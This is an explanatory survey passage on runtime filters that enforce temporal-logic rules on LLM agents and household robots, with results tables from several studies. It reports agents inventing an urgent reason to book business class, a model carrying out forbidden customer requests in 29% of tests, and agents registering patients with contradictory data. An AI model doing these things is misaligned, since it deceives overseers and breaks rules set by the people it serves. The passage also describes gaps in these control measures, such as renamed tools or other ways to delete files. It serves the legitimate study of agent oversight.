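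Developers often rent a language model from another company and use it unmodified, so researchers put the rules in a filter around it. The filter turns each proposed action into labels and checks them against the rules. If the action would break a rule, the filter blocks it, repairs it or sends it back with an explanation. Like a shield or a normative supervisor, the filter needs no penalty, and the rules can stay the same when a developer swaps the model.

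### A safety chip for household robots

*Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) attached LTL rules to robots controlled by GPT-4. An expert writes each rule in English, GPT-4 translates it into LTL, and the expert checks the formula. A program joins the formulas with "and" and compiles the result into one automaton. The safety chip blocks an action if the automaton could no longer reach an accepting state afterwards. GPT-4 then receives an explanation and tries again.

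In one test, the robot Spot had to deliver a book to a bookshelf under ten rules:

1. GPT-4 proposes walking to the bedside table, where the book is. The chip blocks this because Spot must go to the bookshelf first.
2. Spot walks to the bookshelf and then to the bedside table, passing through the hallway. This triggers a duty to visit a statue later.
3. GPT-4 proposes grabbing the book. The chip blocks this because the coffee machine must be on first.
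4. Spot turns on the coffee machine and shelves the book, and GPT-4 proposes stopping. The chip blocks this because shelving the book triggered duties to put the mail on the office table and visit the television.
5. Spot does both, and GPT-4 proposes stopping again. The chip blocks this because of the statue.
6. Spot visits the statue and may stop.

GPT-4 never issued a command to go to the hallway. The chip detected the visit because it tracks the labels during each movement as well as at the end. A filter that read only the commands would have missed it.

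Yang and colleagues also ran 20 simulated household tasks with one to five rules each. One set of rules concerned only the order of visits to four rooms, and the other also concerned objects:

| Agent | Rooms: tasks completed | Rooms: runs without a violation | Objects: tasks completed | Objects: runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 100% | 56% | 100% | 56% |
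| Safety chip, unchecked formulas | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, checked formulas | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With the chip and checked formulas, GPT-4 completed 98% of tasks on the Spot robot and broke no rules in any run. When the rules were only in its prompt, it broke at least one in every run with more than five rules. The experiments used only GPT-4, so they don't show whether the chip works as well with other models. The paper also gives no figures for delay.

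The method in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) keeps track of such rules without an automaton. After every step, it rewrites each formula into one that the rest of the run must satisfy. An operator can then add a rule that uses existing labels without compiling a new automaton.

### Authentication before access

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent-C, a system that enforces temporal rules on an agent's tool calls. Developers write the rules in a small language with predicates such as "Before" and "After". A "Before" rule lets the agent call one tool only if it has already called another, and it can also refer to arguments, earlier results and database records. For each proposed call, a solver checks whether any continuation of the run could still satisfy all the rules. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model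 generate another. After too many failures, it records an error instead.

One rule for an online shop requires the agent to identify a customer before it opens an order. Suppose a customer named Sofia Li wants to return a camera:

| Proposed call | What the solver finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Get order details | No earlier lookup of the customer | Rejected |
| Find user ID by email | No rule against it | Returns her ID |
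| Get order details | Her ID matches the owner of the order | Returns the order |

Kamath and colleagues tested five models on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks with simulated customers. Within each domain, the rules were the same for every model. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. In each pair below, the first number is for the agent without Agent-C and the second is with it:

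| Model | Retail: compliant | Retail: successful | Airline: compliant | Airline: successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23% / 100% | 11% / 42% | 35% / 100% | 12% / 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31% / 100% | 17% / 53% | 31% / 100% | 15% / 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% / 100% | 26% / 53% | 35% / 100% | 17% / 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% / 100% | 77% / 80% | 70% / 100% | 42% / 44% |
| GPT-5 | 92% / 100% | 71% / 74% | 71% / 100% | 38% / 43% |

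Compliance carried over to every model, as the design guarantees for the formal rules, but success in retail ranged from 42% to 80% under the same rules. Enforcement helped the small models most, but it also helped the strong ones. When simulated retail customers deliberately asked for something forbidden, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of tests without Agent-C and in none with it.

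With Qwen3-32B, enforcement increased the average time for an ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds, or by 44%.

### Blocking a call and suggesting another

A model doesn't always find a compliant alternative by itself. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, therefore combined blocking with advice. Their system starts from a company's written manual, which a language model translates into LTL formulas and separate conditions on the arguments of calls. In their example, the manual for business trips requires employees to check the distance before booking and forbids flights of less than 500 km. Business class needs an urgent reason and a lack of economy seats. The first rule is

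¬(book train ∨ book flight) W check distance

where W, "weak until", works like "until" but is also true if the distance check never happens and nobody books anything. MENTOR tracks each route separately, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal. Another formula requires the agent to complete the booking eventually. As with a shield, a program solves a game against the environment to find the calls that would make compliance impossible. It also marks those that bring the agent closer to fulfilling a duty.

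Suppose an employee wants to fly business class from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason:

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Book train | Blocked | Check the distance first |
| Book flight | Blocked | Check the distance first |
| Check distance | Allowed | The result is 700 km, so flying is permitted |
| Book flight, business class | Blocked | Book economy class |
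| Book flight, economy class | Allowed | The booking fulfils the duty |
| End the task | Allowed | No duty remains |

An agent may fail to finish its task if a rule blocks an action without suggesting an alternative. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced rules that each consist of a trigger, a condition and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user to confirm. When Anand and colleagues used AgentSpec on a business-class task, it blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative, and five runs ended without a flight booked.

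MENTOR's main tests come from *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that converts manuals into constraints on sequences of calls. The table shows how many runs passed the benchmark's check without and with MENTOR's written advice. The rules are the same for every model within a column:

| Model | Operations | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% / 61% | 48% / 59% | 12% / 39% | 24% / 60% |
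| Qwen3-8B | 62% / 80% | 48% / 78% | 31% / 53% | 46% / 75% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72% / 79% | 67% / 77% | 46% / 49% | 63% / 67% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 63% / 84% | 41% / 73% | 35% / 49% | 46% / 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 72% / 82% | 71% / 77% | 39% / 53% | 47% / 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 78% | 71% / 80% | 29% / 41% | 67% / 67% |

The results improved in 23 of the 24 combinations, though some of the gains are small and may be due to chance. The advice works only if the model follows it, and Llama sometimes kept making blocked calls. For models that expose the probabilities of their next words, MENTOR can also rule out unsafe calls while the model is writing and make useful ones more likely. The strength of this boost is a numerical setting, so this version again requires some tuning, even though it has no penalty.

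Anand and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible, but they measured it per call. In Operations, adding MENTOR increased Llama's time per call from 0.59 to 0.73 seconds and its calls per task from 4.8 to 8.7, so the total time per task rose from about 3 seconds to about 6.

Prohibitions are easier to enforce than duties, because a filter can stop a call but can't make the model write one. MENTOR keeps a task open while a duty is unfulfilled, but in the MANTRA tests it stopped doing so after 25 calls. Agent-C can also end a session with an error before the model has made a required call.

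### When enforcement makes things worse

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, gave seven models the same artificial tasks, in which the agent had to call arithmetic tools in a prescribed order. The score is the share of constraints the agent satisfied, weighted by importance. In one setting, a filter blocked a violating call with a warning but let it through if the model repeated it. In a stricter setting, repeated violations of the same constraint ended the run:

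| Model | No enforcement | Block and warn | End the run after repeated violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five models, but the two with the best initial scores did slightly worse. Ending runs early left three models with lower scores than no enforcement, because they could not complete the remaining steps. The best response to a violation therefore depends on the model, even under the same rules. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping partway through a real transaction can cause harm, for example by leaving records inconsistent.

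### The same effect through different calls

None of the experiments with Agent-C, MENTOR and the safety chip applied a finished rule unchanged in another domain. Kamath and colleagues wrote separate rules for the shop and the airline, and Anand and colleagues derived new rules from each manual. Their results show that the methods work in several domains, which is weaker evidence that rules transfer than testing the same rule in each domain would be.

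Like the merchant's ban on "extract", the rules name particular actions, so the authentication rule never applies in a shop that calls its tool "fetch order". Even one shop may have several ways to do the same thing. The shop's policy lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and zip code, but the example rule Kamath and colleagues print mentions only the email lookup. By itself, it would lock out a customer who used the other method.

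The problem is worse for agents that write programs. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion by searching the code for a command such as "rm", but Python has other ways to delete a file. Listing what is allowed is safer. Their pouring rule for a household robot stops the action unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. In a new kitchen, the robot might refuse to fill a bucket that isn't on the list, but it wouldn't pour water on an unfamiliar laptop. With rules of this kind, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks in the ten categories tested, while its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%.

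*LEANGUARD* (2026) reuses rules across different tools. It combines a single policy template with 199 human-reviewed tool contracts across seven domains. Each contract describes what a call does, such as reading a record or placing a trade. A policy that permits only reading can then cover every tool, whatever its name, as long as the contracts are correct. Moving the policy to a new domain still requires new contracts.

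Elkoussy and Perez instead trained a small Qwen3 model with the compliance score as part of its reward, an approach similar to a restraining bolt. On familiar types of task with tool names the model had not seen in training, its score rose from 0.647 to 0.772. The trained behaviour therefore carried over to new names to some extent, although the constraints for each task already used those names.

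The arguments of a call matter as well as its name. In a patient-registration test from another benchmark, Anand and colleagues found that the scoring program ignored the arguments. Among the Qwen3 runs without MENTOR that the program counted as successes, 68% had registered the patient with information that contradicted the agent's own lookups.

The labels also have to come from a reliable source. In the business-class task, agents without MENTOR often invented an urgent reason, so MENTOR takes the reason from the employee's request rather than the agent's call. It uses a second language model to read such text, and a poor choice of model can be worse than no filter. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, Qwen3 passed all three runs on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels, but on only 2% when Qwen3.6 did. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an agent for computer incidents whose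 surrounding software checks approvals without relying on the model. In its four demonstration runs, the filter blocked repairs when the approval was missing or out of date.

None of these methods covers what an agent says. In the telephone-support tasks that *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes, the customer has to carry out some of the steps, and a filter on the agent's tool calls cannot stop it from telling the customer to do the wrong thing.

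### Rules translated from text

If a language model can write the rules, a developer can reuse the written policy and generate new rules for the new tools. This makes rebuilding easier, but the translation may be wrong. In the safety-chip tests, unchecked formulas led to more violations and fewer completed tasks. A wrong formula can permit what the English rule forbids or block a step the task needs.

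Even one of the examples that Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 to show it how to translate is wrong. The English rule is "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A", but the formula is

¬grabbed(A) W at(B)

which forbids picking up A before reaching B. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a check that could catch this. A model translates the formal rule back into English without access to the original, and the system compares the two versions. Here, the result would be "Do not pick up A before you have been to B", which reverses the required order. The system also numbers each requirement in the policy to detect any that have no rule.

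MENTOR tests its translations on examples. One model writes the rules, and a second invents sequences of calls and marks each as compliant or not. A program looks for disagreements, and a third model settles those that remain. This can correct many mistakes, but the models may all misread the same ambiguous sentence. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous policies can produce incomplete or incorrect rules, and that a simple rule language may lose conditions about time.

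The choice of translator matters more in some domains than in others. With Qwen3 as the agent in Operations, 64% of tasks passed in all three runs when Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules, but 34% did when Qwen3.8 wrote them. In retail, the figures were 39% and 42%. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) points out that smaller models often struggle to write valid and consistent formulas, and uses automated reasoning to find contradictions.

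Strong models can already write such rules well. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the retail rules for Agent-C, Qwen3-8B achieved 100% compliance and 42% success, the same as with handwritten rules. Perfect compliance alone is weak evidence, because an agent can comply perfectly with a mistranslated rule. The identical success rate is more reassuring, but Kamath and colleagues tested the generated rules with only one model in one domain, and without the customers who deliberately ask for something forbidden.

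Human review helps but doesn't guarantee that rules match the written policy exactly. A model drafted the 45 rules in *LEANGUARD* for retail, airline and telecom agents, and people corrected them. Two of the rules are still stricter than the policy, so the evaluation separately counts the calls they block.
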